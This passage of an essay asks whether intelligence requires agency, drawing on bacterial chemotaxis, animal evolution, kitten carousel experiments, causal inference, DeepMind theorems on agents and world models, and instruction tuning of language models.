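Mattingly and colleagues also derived the fastest drift that a given amount of information allows:

```
v_d / v_0  ≤  F × √( ln 2 × I / (12 × D_r) )
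```

Here v_d is the speed of drift up the gradient, v_0 is the swimming speed, and I is the information rate in bits per second. D_r measures how quickly collisions with water molecules turn the cell off course, and F depends on how the cell runs and tumbles (about 0.53 for a typical cell). Because of the square root, a hundredfold cut in information lowers the maximum drift speed only tenfold. A hundredth of a bit per second is enough for a cell to climb the gradient at about 6 per cent of its swimming speed. The real cells used their information efficiently, reaching about 66 per cent of the maximum drift speed it allowed.

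*E. coli* could, however, have had far more information. In a follow-up, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much information an ideal sensor could get from molecules arriving at random at the cell. In shallow gradients, *E. coli* captures around 1 per cent of that or less, because its own signalling proteins are noisy. The species has been successful even though it senses far less well than physics allows. Biophysicists had long suspected that bacteria were close to that limit.

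A defender of the knowledge-first view could object, with some force, that these figures leave out what the species has inherited. Natural selection has given *E. coli* receptors for useful chemicals and a memory whose length suits its way of swimming, and both could count as knowledge stored in the genome. But the cell cannot use this inheritance to solve a problem for which selection has not prepared it. For example, *E. coli* can use glycerol as food but was not attracted to it in Adler's experiments, which Lecuit also reproduces. The bacterium therefore has functional agency and almost no intelligence.

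*E. coli* is a modern organism, with a swimming apparatus that took a long time to evolve. The first cells may not have been able to swim. So although *E. coli* shows that agency is possible with very little knowledge, we have to infer what the earliest agents were like from other evidence.

### Acting without a brain

For most of the history of life, every organism was a single cell or a simple colony of cells. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues date the earliest unambiguous fossils of many-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) to 1.63 billion years ago. The earliest accepted single-celled eukaryotes come from the same deposits, which is surprising if the step from one cell to many was slow and difficult. Newman and colleagues ask whether the agency that single cells already had made this step easier, but they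 leave the question open. Animals split from their closest single-celled relatives more than 600 million years ago.

Unlike a bacterium, a many-celled animal has to coordinate its cells, and some animals do this without a nervous system. *Trichoplax*, a flat marine animal a few millimetres across, has no nerve or muscle cells. It glides over surfaces on tiny hairs, stops when it reaches algae, digests them and moves on. Chai and Railton use the larva of a sponge as their example of an agent with a low profile. The larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a coral reef to attach itself.

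Jellyfish have nerve cells but no central brain, and at least some of them can learn. In 2023 Bielecki and colleagues put box jellyfish, which normally live among mangrove roots, into a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. The faint grey stripes looked like distant roots, so at first the animals kept bumping into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes they were hitting it about half as often. They had learned from the collisions that a faint stripe can mean a nearby obstacle.

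The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 nerve cells and finds food partly as *E. coli* does, by turning more often when the concentration of an attractive chemical falls. But the worm's preferences change with experience. If it has gone hungry in the presence of salt, it later avoids salt, which it would otherwise approach. *E. coli* has no comparable way to learn that a chemical no longer indicates food.

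These species show that acting as a whole body does not require nerves and that learning does not require a brain. They support the order in which biologists think these abilities appeared, but they can't prove it, because they are alive today and their nervous systems have been evolving for as long as ours.

### From choosing to planning

In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (2019), the neuroscientist Paul Cisek tried to reconstruct the order in which mechanisms of behaviour evolved on the line that leads to mammals. He began with the simplest form of behaviour and added new mechanisms in roughly the order that comparisons between species suggest. Psychologists usually begin instead by dividing the mind into perception, thought and action, and then look for each in the brain.

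The starting point is feedback control, in which an animal's action changes its situation and the new situation affects what the animal does next. An early refinement let animals switch between staying to use the food at hand and leaving to search elsewhere. In early vertebrates, a midbrain structure called the tectum linked places in the visual field to movements towards or away from them. In mammals, the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, expanded and came to contain parallel circuits for different kinds of action, which compete as the situation changes. At every stage in this reconstruction, any system for thinking is already connected to movement.

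An animal that can do several things has to avoid starting them all at once. In vertebrates, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do much to prevent this. They normally inhibit the brain's movement centres and release one action by briefly lifting the inhibition on it. In 2011 Stephenson-Jones and colleagues found nearly the same circuitry in the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. The circuit therefore probably evolved before that split, long before the first mammals.

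Planning appears to have come later. A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes pauses and looks one way and then the other. In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats during such pauses. Cells there normally fire when the rat is at a particular place, but during the pauses they fired for places ahead of the rat, first along one path and then along the other. The rat seemed to be trying out routes before taking them. The recordings alone don't prove that it chose its route this way, but they link a basic form of planning to the system that tracks the animal's position as it moves.

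In *Free Agents*, Mitchell describes a similar progression, from control of action to thought detached from action. For the simplest creatures, a signal's meaning is the action to take in response. As more nerve cells evolved between sensing and movement, animals could register something without immediately acting on it. Later they could keep it in mind, compare it with alternatives and imagine what was not there. Humans can also think about their own reasons.

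Not every lineage had to follow this sequence. Crows and octopuses also solve new problems, with brains organised differently from those of mammals. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably a small, worm-like animal, so flexible intelligence must have evolved more than once. Each time, it evolved in animals that already moved around and found food.

### Where agency begins

People who accept this history still disagree about when agency began. Mitchell, who understands agency as acting in the world for reasons of one's own, told Quanta Magazine that "all living organisms can act as causal entities". He warns against using a definition to sort everything into agents and non-agents, because he thinks agency comes in many forms and degrees.

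The psychologist Michael Tomasello sets a higher bar. Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, argues that evolution cannot prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. It has instead built some organisms to pursue goals, decide how to reach them in the current situation and monitor how well the attempt is going. He proposes four types of agency among the ancestors of humans:

- goal-directed agency in early vertebrates
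- intentional agency in early mammals, which could try out actions mentally before taking them
- rational agency in early apes, which could also reflect on their own decisions
- shared agency in early humans, who could form joint goals

The first organisms do not qualify. In Tomasello's 2022 book they are single cells that simply moved around with their mouths open.

Tomasello models agency as feedback control, so it is less obvious why *E. coli* should not count as an agent. Its swimming changes the concentration around it, and that change affects its swimming. He can reply that the bacterium does not compare its situation with a goal and then choose between ways of reaching it. Adaptation holds the activity of CheA inside the cell steady, and no part of the cell represents being near food. This distinction is reasonable, but it separates kinds of control, so Mitchell could accept everything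 Tomasello claims about how the bacterium works and still call it an agent.

Other positions fall in between. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* dates purposeful behaviour to the beginning of animal life. Newman and colleagues think single cells probably have agency, and ask whether some of the chemical systems that came before life already had it.

The choice of starting point changes what it means to say that agency came first:

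| Agency begins with | Held by | Roughly when | What already existed | Did agency come before intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Mitchell | More than 3 billion years ago | Chemistry | Yes, by a very long time |
| Animals | The Transmitter | More than 600 million years ago | Cells that sense, move and briefly remember | Yes |
| Early vertebrates | Tomasello | About 500 million years ago | Nervous systems and probably simple learning | Depends on whether simple learning counts as intelligence |

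If every living thing is an agent, as Mitchell's definition implies, then agency came before intelligence. But it also came before everything else that evolved in living things, including eyes and feathers, so its early appearance gives no special reason to think that intelligence depends on it.

Under Tomasello's definition, the claim that agency came first is more informative but also more doubtful. Worms learn, and so do jellyfish, whose line separated from ours before there were vertebrates. If the common ancestor of worms and jellyfish could also learn, one ingredient of intelligence is older than the agency Tomasello describes. His main evidence that an animal is an agent is also close to the usual description of intelligence: the animal behaves flexibly, especially in new situations. Much the same behaviour would therefore count as evidence for both agency and intelligence, so it is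 not surprising that they appear together.

Part of the dispute is therefore about which capacities to call "agency", a question that fossils cannot settle. Both sides can still agree that organisms were sensing their surroundings and adjusting their movements in useful ways long before any of them could plan.

### Did the two evolve together?

Chai and Railton think that neither agency nor intelligence could have developed far without the other. They observe that even a very simple agent can reach goals. A small amount of agency was therefore already useful, which helps to explain how agency could arise from parts that were not agents. The earliest agents had to solve the problems of surviving and reproducing where they lived, and acting towards goals while learning from the results is a good way to solve such problems. Over time, some lineages came to handle more kinds of problem in more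 environments, which Chai and Railton think was possible only because their agency developed as well.

According to Chai and Railton, we can credit a system with solving a problem partly because it keeps adjusting when the results of its actions differ from what it expected. A grain of sand that a current carries to a sheltered spot, by contrast, has not solved anything.

The argument works less well for the earliest organisms than for later ones. A bacterium adjusts to changes in chemical concentration, but it hardly learns anything from its actions that would help it with a new problem. At that stage, improvement came mostly from natural selection rather than individual learning. Simple agency seems to have existed for a very long time without much intelligence developing.

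The idea that agency and intelligence evolved together, each making the other more valuable, is more convincing for animals that learn. A rat that can imagine two routes benefits only if it can hold back, choose one and carry it out. An animal capable of many actions gets more use out of them if it can predict their results. Tomasello's stages also fit this pattern, since each new type of agency brings a new form of decision-making.

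The agency-first view and the co-development view may therefore each be right about a different period. The kind of agency bacteria have came first, and agency that involves planning and acting for reasons probably evolved together with intelligence. This is what we would expect if Dung is right that even the simplest forms of the latter need some intelligence.

### From what happened to what must happen

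The order in which agency and intelligence evolved does not yet show that an intelligent machine must be an agent, because evolution could reach intelligence only through organisms that survived and reproduced at every step. Brains use a lot of energy. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. An animal that understood its surroundings perfectly but could not act on them would use energy on its brain without gaining any benefit.

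Evolutionary history provides little evidence about whether intelligence requires agency. If it does, every intelligent species should be an agent. But we would expect the same even if it doesn't, because natural selection would have eliminated any species that knew a great deal and did nothing. The separate origins of intelligence in crows, octopuses and mammals add little, because the same selection pressure acted on all three.

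Unlike an organism, a language model does not have to sustain itself. Its developers can pay for its electricity for months after pretraining, even if it is useless on its own. It can also draw on text by people who have already acted in the world. Abilities that came late in evolution were among the first that engineers reproduced. The Transmitter quotes the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who remarked almost 40 years ago that computers could match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old's perception and movement.

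The Transmitter draws a different lesson from Moravec. It argues that agency seems easy to us only because hundreds of millions of years of evolution have made animals good at it, and that engineers should therefore study how animals manage it. This may well be good advice for anyone who wants to build a robot that can run a household, but the difficulty of building agency doesn't show that intelligence requires it.

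Animals that have stopped moving provide a stronger case that intelligence depends on agency. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a place to settle, then attaches itself there and breaks down much of its nervous system. Clams, which mostly stay put, have no proper brain, although they are molluscs, like octopuses. Animals that do less tend to have simpler nervous systems. But saving energy explains this pattern just as well. An animal that no longer moves around uses less energy if it loses nerve cells it no longer needs, whether or not intelligence could in principle exist without action.

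How animals think may be more informative than the fact that all thinking animals act. In rats, planning draws on the cells that keep track of where the animal is. If Cisek's reconstruction is right, much of the mammalian brain elaborates older circuits for controlling behaviour. So intelligence in mammals may literally depend on circuits for action. But evolution almost always modifies existing structures, so we would expect such reuse even if intelligence could arise in other ways. The case that intelligence requires this arrangement would be stronger if engineers who started from scratch kept finding that they needed it.

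Chai and Railton's machine examples offer some support to both sides. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input. It improved by acting and observing the results, much as the agency-first view would suggest. However, it had no body to maintain and nothing to lose, so at most it supports the claim that intelligence depends on functional agency. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, takes no actions beyond predicting, and people do not usually consider it an agent. It solves a problem that biologists had worked on for decades, but it solves only that kind of problem. Neither program has the breadth that the definition of intelligence requires, and the disagreement is about whether a system can acquire that breadth without acting.

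## Whether learning about causes requires acting

Mitchell gives a reason to expect broad intelligence to require action, regardless of how evolution happened to go. An intelligent animal can act appropriately in situations it has never met. To do so, it has to know what causes what, because a regularity that held in familiar situations may fail in a new one. For example, night reliably follows day without being caused by it. Mitchell argues that the only way to be sure that X causes Y is to intervene, for instance by preventing X and checking whether Y still happens. It would follow that general intelligence will not arise in systems that only receive data. They would have to act, either through a robot's body or as software in a simulated environment.

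Mitchell adds that animals have little time, energy and experience to learn from, and suggests that this scarcity pushes them to look for general causal principles. Chai and Railton argue that whenever an agent acts with an expectation, it runs a small experiment, because the result can show that its picture of the world was wrong.

Mitchell's description of AI systems as highly specialised, written in 2023, has aged badly. His argument about causes doesn't rest on it.

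### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the difference between observing and intervening an exact form. Suppose a sealed box has two lamps, X and Y, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). Someone writes down the state of both lamps at many random moments and finds these probabilities:

```
P(X=1) = 0.5      P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8      P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2
```

The second figure is the probability that Y is on given that we see X on. Both lamps are therefore on 40 per cent of the time, both are off 40 per cent of the time, and each is on alone 10 per cent of the time. These figures stay the same if we swap the names of the lamps, so they fit a box in which X switches Y just as well as a box in which Y switches X.

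Now suppose that someone forces X on. Pearl writes the probability that Y is then on as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). Forcing a variable disconnects it from its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system as it was, so we calculate the result by deleting the term that normally determines X:

```
If X causes Y:   P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)
                 delete P(x):      P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8

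If Y causes X:   P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)
                 delete P(x | y):  P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1)       = 0.5
```

A million more observations would not help someone choose between 0.8 and 0.5. Forcing X on twenty times usually would, because Y should then come on about 16 times in the first box and about 10 times in the second. A hidden timer that drives both lamps could also produce the original figures, and Y would again come on about half the time when X was forced on. To distinguish the timer from the second box, someone would have to force Y as well.

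The difficulty is general. In 2022 Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved the causal hierarchy theorem. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) summarises it as showing that even complete knowledge of what one would observe is almost always not enough to answer every question about interventions. "Almost always" here means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

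With further assumptions, observation can be enough to identify a cause. If the records show that light X always comes on a moment before light Y, then Y cannot be causing X to light, although a hidden timer could be causing both. In 2008 Hoyer and colleagues showed that if an effect is a curved function of its cause plus independent noise, a model of that form usually fits the data only in the direction from cause to effect. Astronomers cannot move the Moon to test its effect on the tides, but they can infer that effect by assuming that gravity works there as it does in experiments on Earth.

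So Mitchell is nearly right about observation alone. Somebody has to intervene, but that doesn't mean the learner has to, so his conclusion needs a further step.

### The kittens in the carousel

The best-known evidence that learners must act comes from kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein took ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in complete darkness, and put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness, and a linkage transmitted its movements to a gondola that carried the other. Both saw the striped walls move past in much the same way, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

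In the main group of eight pairs, the active kittens spent between 9 and 63 hours in the carousel before they began to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, which their passive partners did not yet do. Held and Hein also tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a plank across a sheet of glass with a patterned floor just beneath the glass on one side and far below it on the other. Every active kitten stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 trials, while the passive kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens passed both tests.

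*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a later experiment that tested whether being carried had made the passive kittens timid or slow to respond. Held's group covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten passed the tests when it could use only the eye that had been open during walking, and failed when it could use only the other. General timidity would have affected its performance with both eyes.

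A difference in attention is harder to rule out. Other researchers had difficulty replicating the carousel result, and one team suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. The team gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Without walking, both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to attend to did not. Only the go-cart drivers were causing their own movement, so the success of the kittens with toy cars counts against the claim that self-produced movement is necessary.

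Held's experiments with people raise a different problem for Mitchell's argument. Volunteers wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, while those whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. In a follow-up, volunteers who steered the wheelchair themselves still failed to adapt. They chose where to go and saw the results, which is intervening by any ordinary standard, but they apparently lacked feedback from walking, the movement they needed to correct. Other laboratories found no difference between active and passive volunteers, and some reported adaptation without any movement.

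Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three claims about action in perceptual learning: that it helps, that it is a necessary cause, and that it is part of the learning itself. The evidence supports the first claim well and the second for some skills at most, but it does little to decide the third. The evidence concerns where a cat puts its paws and where a person points, and nobody tested whether the passive kittens had learned less about what causes what.

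### Meaning and the control of action

Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argue more broadly in *Generating Meaning* (2024) that meaning is grounded in the control of action. For example, a squirrel perceives a gap between two branches as something it can clear or fall into, and its sense of the distance is tied to its own jumps. A system that has only read about gaps can connect the word "gap" with "distance", "branch" and "fall", but nothing it does will ever succeed or fail because of a gap.

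*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that rival neuroscientific theories disagree about how the brain makes predictions but agree that it develops and keeps them only so far as they improve its control of behaviour. A language model, by contrast, is at first trained only to predict. The paper therefore expects that a system trained on records may talk fluently about how to do a task yet judge poorly whether it can do it with the tools it has, or how to recover when something goes wrong.

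This weakness affects one kind of causal knowledge more than another. How hard to press the brake in an unfamiliar car depends on the car and the driver's foot, so a driver can't learn it from a book. By contrast, the fact that smoking causes lung cancer doesn't depend on who is learning it, and people can learn it without smoking. Held's results with prisms concern skills like braking, so they give Pezzulo and colleagues good support on skills but much less on knowledge that people can write down and pass on.

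A defender could reply that written knowledge has meaning only for readers who have bodies and have already learned by acting. That may be true. But if a system that had never acted could answer new questions about interventions as well as an expert, and its words still lacked meaning in this sense, the dispute would no longer be about intelligence but about what understanding is.

### Records of other people's interventions

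In 1854 the physician John Snow compared two companies that supplied water to the same districts of south London. One had recently moved its intake up the Thames, above the city's sewage, and the other had not. During that year's cholera epidemic, the disease killed 37 people per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 315 per 10,000 supplied by the second. Snow learned about a cause without intervening himself, because a water company had already intervened for reasons unrelated to his research.

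The main reply to Mitchell generalises from cases of this kind. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that passive data need not be observational, because a learner can passively receive data that came from someone else's experiments. The results in a scientific article, for example, are still experimental for someone who only reads about them. A language model's training text contains many such results, along with everyday ones, such as programmers' accounts of changing a line of code and seeing whether the fault disappeared.

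Pearl was more pessimistic. In a passage that Lampinen and colleagues quote, he argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data is limited to associations, however sophisticated the property. The causal hierarchy theorem supports this for purely observational data, but it doesn't apply in the same way to text in which people report what they did and what happened next.

This works only if the reader can tell which records describe interventions, though. If somebody forced X on in half the records from the box in which Y switches X, and the log doesn't mark those cases, the reader will find Y on in 60 per cent of the records where X is on. That figure mixes 80 per cent from the ordinary records with 50 per cent from the forced ones, so it is wrong for both. If the log marks the forced cases, the reader can see the 50 per cent and work out that X doesn't switch Y.

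Human language often indicates whether someone intervened or only observed. "I unplugged the router and the light went off" describes an intervention, while "the light was off whenever the internet was down" describes an observation. But people usually have reasons for what they do, and a record may omit them. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug can appear to kill people even when it saves lives. Readers can allow for this only if they learn how the doctors chose whom to treat.

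A more basic limit is that records can answer a causal question only if people have already run experiments that answer it, directly or by inference. To learn how a new box is wired, somebody still has to force a lamp on. Mitchell could still argue, then, that a system capable of handling truly new situations must be able to find things out for itself.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could learn how to find things out without doing any experiments during training. Each problem had five variables, A to E, and a new pattern of causes and effects. The system first had five turns to set variables to values of its choice and see how the others changed. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible.

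The system learned entirely by imitation, training to predict the moves of an expert program. The expert solved many such problems by first intervening on each variable in turn and then using the results to choose the best action. D had no direct or indirect effect on E in any of the training problems, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test problems. A system that had merely memorised which variables mattered in training would have ignored D.

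Instead, the system scored close to the best possible result. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with simpler strategies that might also have earned a good score, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value of the target, or relying on correlations. Its choices matched the expert's method much better than they matched any of these. When each problem had ten variables but only five were relevant, the system learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had not seen that combination before.

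In a follow-up test, the trained system could not learn the causal structure of a new problem when it could only watch the variables and not set them. It had learned from records how to experiment, but it still had to carry out experiments on the new problem.

Another test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The task involved objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features secretly determined the reward. The model had to choose which object to alter and how, then use the result to pick the right object. Its prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the features, and the test used the third. The model succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning as well as the moves.

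These problems were small, their causes never formed loops, expert demonstrations were unlimited, and Chinchilla chose from a list of options. Lampinen and colleagues had also selected its four examples by checking which ones worked best on new problems about the two familiar features. They stress that both machines and animals often learn more effectively by acting. Still, the results refute the claim that a learner must intervene during its own training to acquire a general method for discovering causes.

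Newer language models do not always experiment well. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen et al., 2025) tested several of them on a task that psychologists use with children, in which some objects make a machine switch on. The models reliably worked out the rule when any one of the right objects was enough, but did much worse when the machine needed two objects together, even if the evidence was just as good. Human adults make a similar mistake, so the models may have learned it from human text. More capable models have since replaced those tested, so the study doesn't show how well the best current ones would do.

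In July 2026 Chai and Railton still described language models' ability to answer "what if?" questions as "relatively shallow", though this was an overall judgement, not a test result. Scores from today's released models would be hard to use in this dispute, because reinforcement learning has given these models practice in acting after pretraining. Mitchell could attribute a good score to that practice, while an opponent could attribute it to the text. A fair test would take models with the same pretraining, give only some of them practice in acting, and compare them all on causal systems that no text describes.

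### What a robust agent must know about causes

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about the converse question, whether acting well requires knowledge.

The theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns agents that keep making good decisions when their surroundings change. The agent's payoff depends on its decision and on some variables in the environment. Someone intervenes on those variables and tells the agent what has changed. The agent then has to choose well without practising in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects.

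They measure performance by regret, the amount by which the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. Suppose the agent has zero regret after every change in a broad class, which includes forcing variables to fixed values and choosing between such interventions at random. Then, for almost all environments, an outsider who knows the payoffs can work out from the agent's choices alone which of the variables that affect the payoff cause which others, and with what probabilities. If there is some regret, the outsider gets an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small.

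The two lamps illustrate the proof. An agent bets on whether Y will be on or off. It wins 2 if it correctly bets that Y will be on, 1 if it correctly bets that Y will be off, and nothing if it is wrong. We want to find p, the probability that Y is on when someone forces X on, but we can see only the agent's bets. So we announce a lottery. With probability q, we will force X on and let Y respond. Otherwise, we will force Y off.

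```
probability that Y is on:        q × p
expected payoff of betting on:   2 × q × p
expected payoff of betting off:  1 − q × p

the two are equal when           q = 1 / (3p)
```

If q is low, the agent should bet on "off". We raise q gradually and note where the agent changes its bet. A change at about 0.42 means that p is 0.8, so X switches Y. A change at about 0.67 means that p is 0.5, which is what we would find if Y switched X. We learn this from the agent's bets alone, and it could not have changed its bet at the right point unless its way of choosing depended on the wiring. The full proof repeats this for one variable after another.

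The theorem makes a strong assumption about the agent, that it can cope with interventions on every relevant variable. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables on which its payoff depends. This holds for a program that classifies X-rays, but not for most robots or game-playing programs. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to those systems, because the second assumption serves mainly to simplify the proof.

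Combined with the causal hierarchy theorem, this result supports part of Mitchell's position. An agent that adapts so robustly must have a causal model, and observational data almost never determine one without further assumptions, so observations alone are not enough to train such an agent. But the result about robust agents applies however they learned, including from records of other people's interventions.

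### What a general agent must know about its world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents given new goals rather than new surroundings. They also allowed the agent's actions to affect its environment. A world model, in their sense, gives the probability that taking action a in state s will lead to state s′. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can see the whole state, that the probabilities don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other.

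Their agents receive a goal and choose actions accordingly. Goals can be sequences, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", and they can offer alternatives. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From such an agent's choices one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error no greater than this:

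```
|P̂ − P|  ≤  √( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )
```

For an outcome with a true probability of 0.8, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Depth of goals, n | Agent with δ = 0.1 | Agent with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that achieves long goals only a tenth as often as it could must have a fairly accurate model, except of rare events. The possible error can be large compared with a very small probability, so an imperfect agent may know nothing about some unlikely outcomes.

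The proof again gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.8, and that the agent will press it 100 times. It can aim for the door to open more than r times, or at most r times, and we can tell from its actions which goal it has chosen. The first goal is more likely to succeed when r is low, and the second when r is high. A perfect agent switches to the second goal when r reaches 80, the median number of openings, so we can use the switching point to estimate the probability to within about 0.01. A less reliable agent may choose the wrong goal when the two are about equally likely to succeed, which makes the switching point less clear and the estimate less precise.

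Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate next state. To choose between two buttons, such an agent needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. The theorem implies a world model only for agents that can pursue many different goals over many steps, so it is compatible with *E. coli* having functional agency without one.

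In an experiment in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers trained agents on records of random actions and extracted a world model from the agents' choices. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The world model's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at close to the rate expected from the theorem. Like the agents in the study by Lampinen and colleagues, these agents became competent by learning from actions they had not chosen, although random actions are much less instructive than an expert's.

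The theorem shows only that an agent's way of choosing contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The agent also doesn't need to know everything about causes. If two features of the environment always change in the same time step, it can achieve every goal without knowing which of them affects the other, but it would have to know this to cope with interventions on those features. Adapting to new surroundings can therefore require more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

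Richens and colleagues left open whether their result holds when an agent sees only part of its environment. As its title indicates, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to those cases. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

### Why knowledge does not supply a goal

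The two theorems show that an agent that already performs well must have knowledge. They do not show that having knowledge makes a system an agent, so they do not support the knowledge-first view, even though they connect agency closely with knowledge.

Richens and Everitt also proved a result in the other direction. Given an accurate causal model and a way of scoring outcomes, one can work out the best decision after any intervention. The scores have to come from outside the model, however. A complete model of the box with two lamps shows how to keep Y on or off, but it contains no reason to do either. In the 2025 theorem, too, the agent receives its goal along with information about its situation. Both theorems are about functional agency and apply whether a goal comes from an engineer, a user or an organism's need to stay alive.

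The theorems don't give the agency-first view much support either, because they make capable agency depend on knowledge and not the other way round. They fit the co-development view better, at least for agents that pursue many goals over long periods, because such agents cannot become more capable without learning more about their world. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the evolution of cognition. An animal that has to carry out long tasks correctly the first time, because a mistake could kill it, needs a world model. The same model could then support other abilities, such as imagining what might have happened, so biologists would not need a special cause for each one. The theorem shows only what such an animal would need to know, and finding out whether evolution took this route requires evidence about animals.

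For artificial systems, the theorems don't explain how a system with a world model comes to use it to pursue a goal, so the knowledge-first view still has to explain this. Learning from text might be part of the explanation. The people who recorded their interventions were also pursuing goals, so a system that learns to predict their words may also learn to imitate how they pursued them.

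## How a system trained to predict is turned into an agent

A system could know exactly what each of its possible actions would lead to and still have nothing to favour one action over another. Decision theorists write the missing step as a rule:

```
a* = argmax over a of  Σ_s P(s | a) × U(s)
```

Here a is an action, s is an outcome, and P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes that action. A world model supplies this probability. U(s) is the outcome's utility, a number for how desirable it is. For each action, the rule multiplies every outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the results. It then picks a*, the action with the highest total.

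Suppose that pressing a switch lights a lamp with probability 0.9, and that the lamp comes on with probability 0.1 if nobody presses it. Four systems that all know these probabilities would choose as follows:

| System | Total for pressing | Total for not pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks light (light = 1, dark = 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | Press |
| Seeks dark (light = 0, dark = 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | Don't press |
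| Indifferent (light = 1, dark = 1) | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Has no U | None | None | No reason to do either |

Without a utility function U, more knowledge would not help the system choose an action. If it learned that the lamp's owner likes to read at night, it could predict that light would please the owner. But the owner's pleasure is another outcome that would need a utility.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. He allowed for exceptions, since a very simple system can't have a goal it is unable to represent. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is worth doing and do it. Bostrom answers that he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends,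 which a system could have without caring about any moral truths it discovered. His claim is about agents that already have goals, so it leaves open whether something could be intelligent without having any goal.

A functional agent doesn't have to store U as a list of numbers. *E. coli* has no such list, yet it adjusts its swimming in ways that usually bring it to food. A predictor could likewise become an agent by acquiring anything that serves the same function as that list.

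### Instructions, and the habit of following them

A user's request gives a model a goal only if the model already tends to do what people ask. A model fresh from pretraining may simply continue the text instead. Given the line "Write a poem about the sea", it might add another exercise, as if the line came from a school worksheet.

Developers train a predictive model to use its knowledge for the user's purposes. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on good responses that people had written. Then they asked people to rank the model's answers and used reinforcement learning to make the kinds they preferred more likely. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly held less knowledge,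 but it was more likely to use it for what the user wanted.

The goal of such a system therefore comes partly from its developers, who give it a general disposition to do what users ask, and partly from each user, who tells it what to do but usually leaves things out. Someone who types "keep the lamp on" doesn't mention the electricity bill or the neighbour's bedroom window, so the model has to infer those concerns from what people normally mean.

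### Imitating people who have goals

A defender of the knowledge-first view can point out that a model's knowledge includes a great deal about agents. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, developed this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). People write to achieve something, but they mostly leave their goals and beliefs out of the text. A model predicts the next words better if it infers what the writer wanted, and the inferred goal then shapes the words it produces.

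The lamp shows how this could work. Imagine a collection of stories in which half the characters want light and half want darkness. Those who want light press the switch 90 per cent of the time, and the others press it 10 per cent of the time, by mistake. The sentence "It was too dark to read" appears in 80 per cent of the stories about characters who want light and in 5 per cent of the others. If g stands for the character's goal, an ideal predictor calculates:

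```
P(press | text) = Σ_g P(g | text) × P(press | g)

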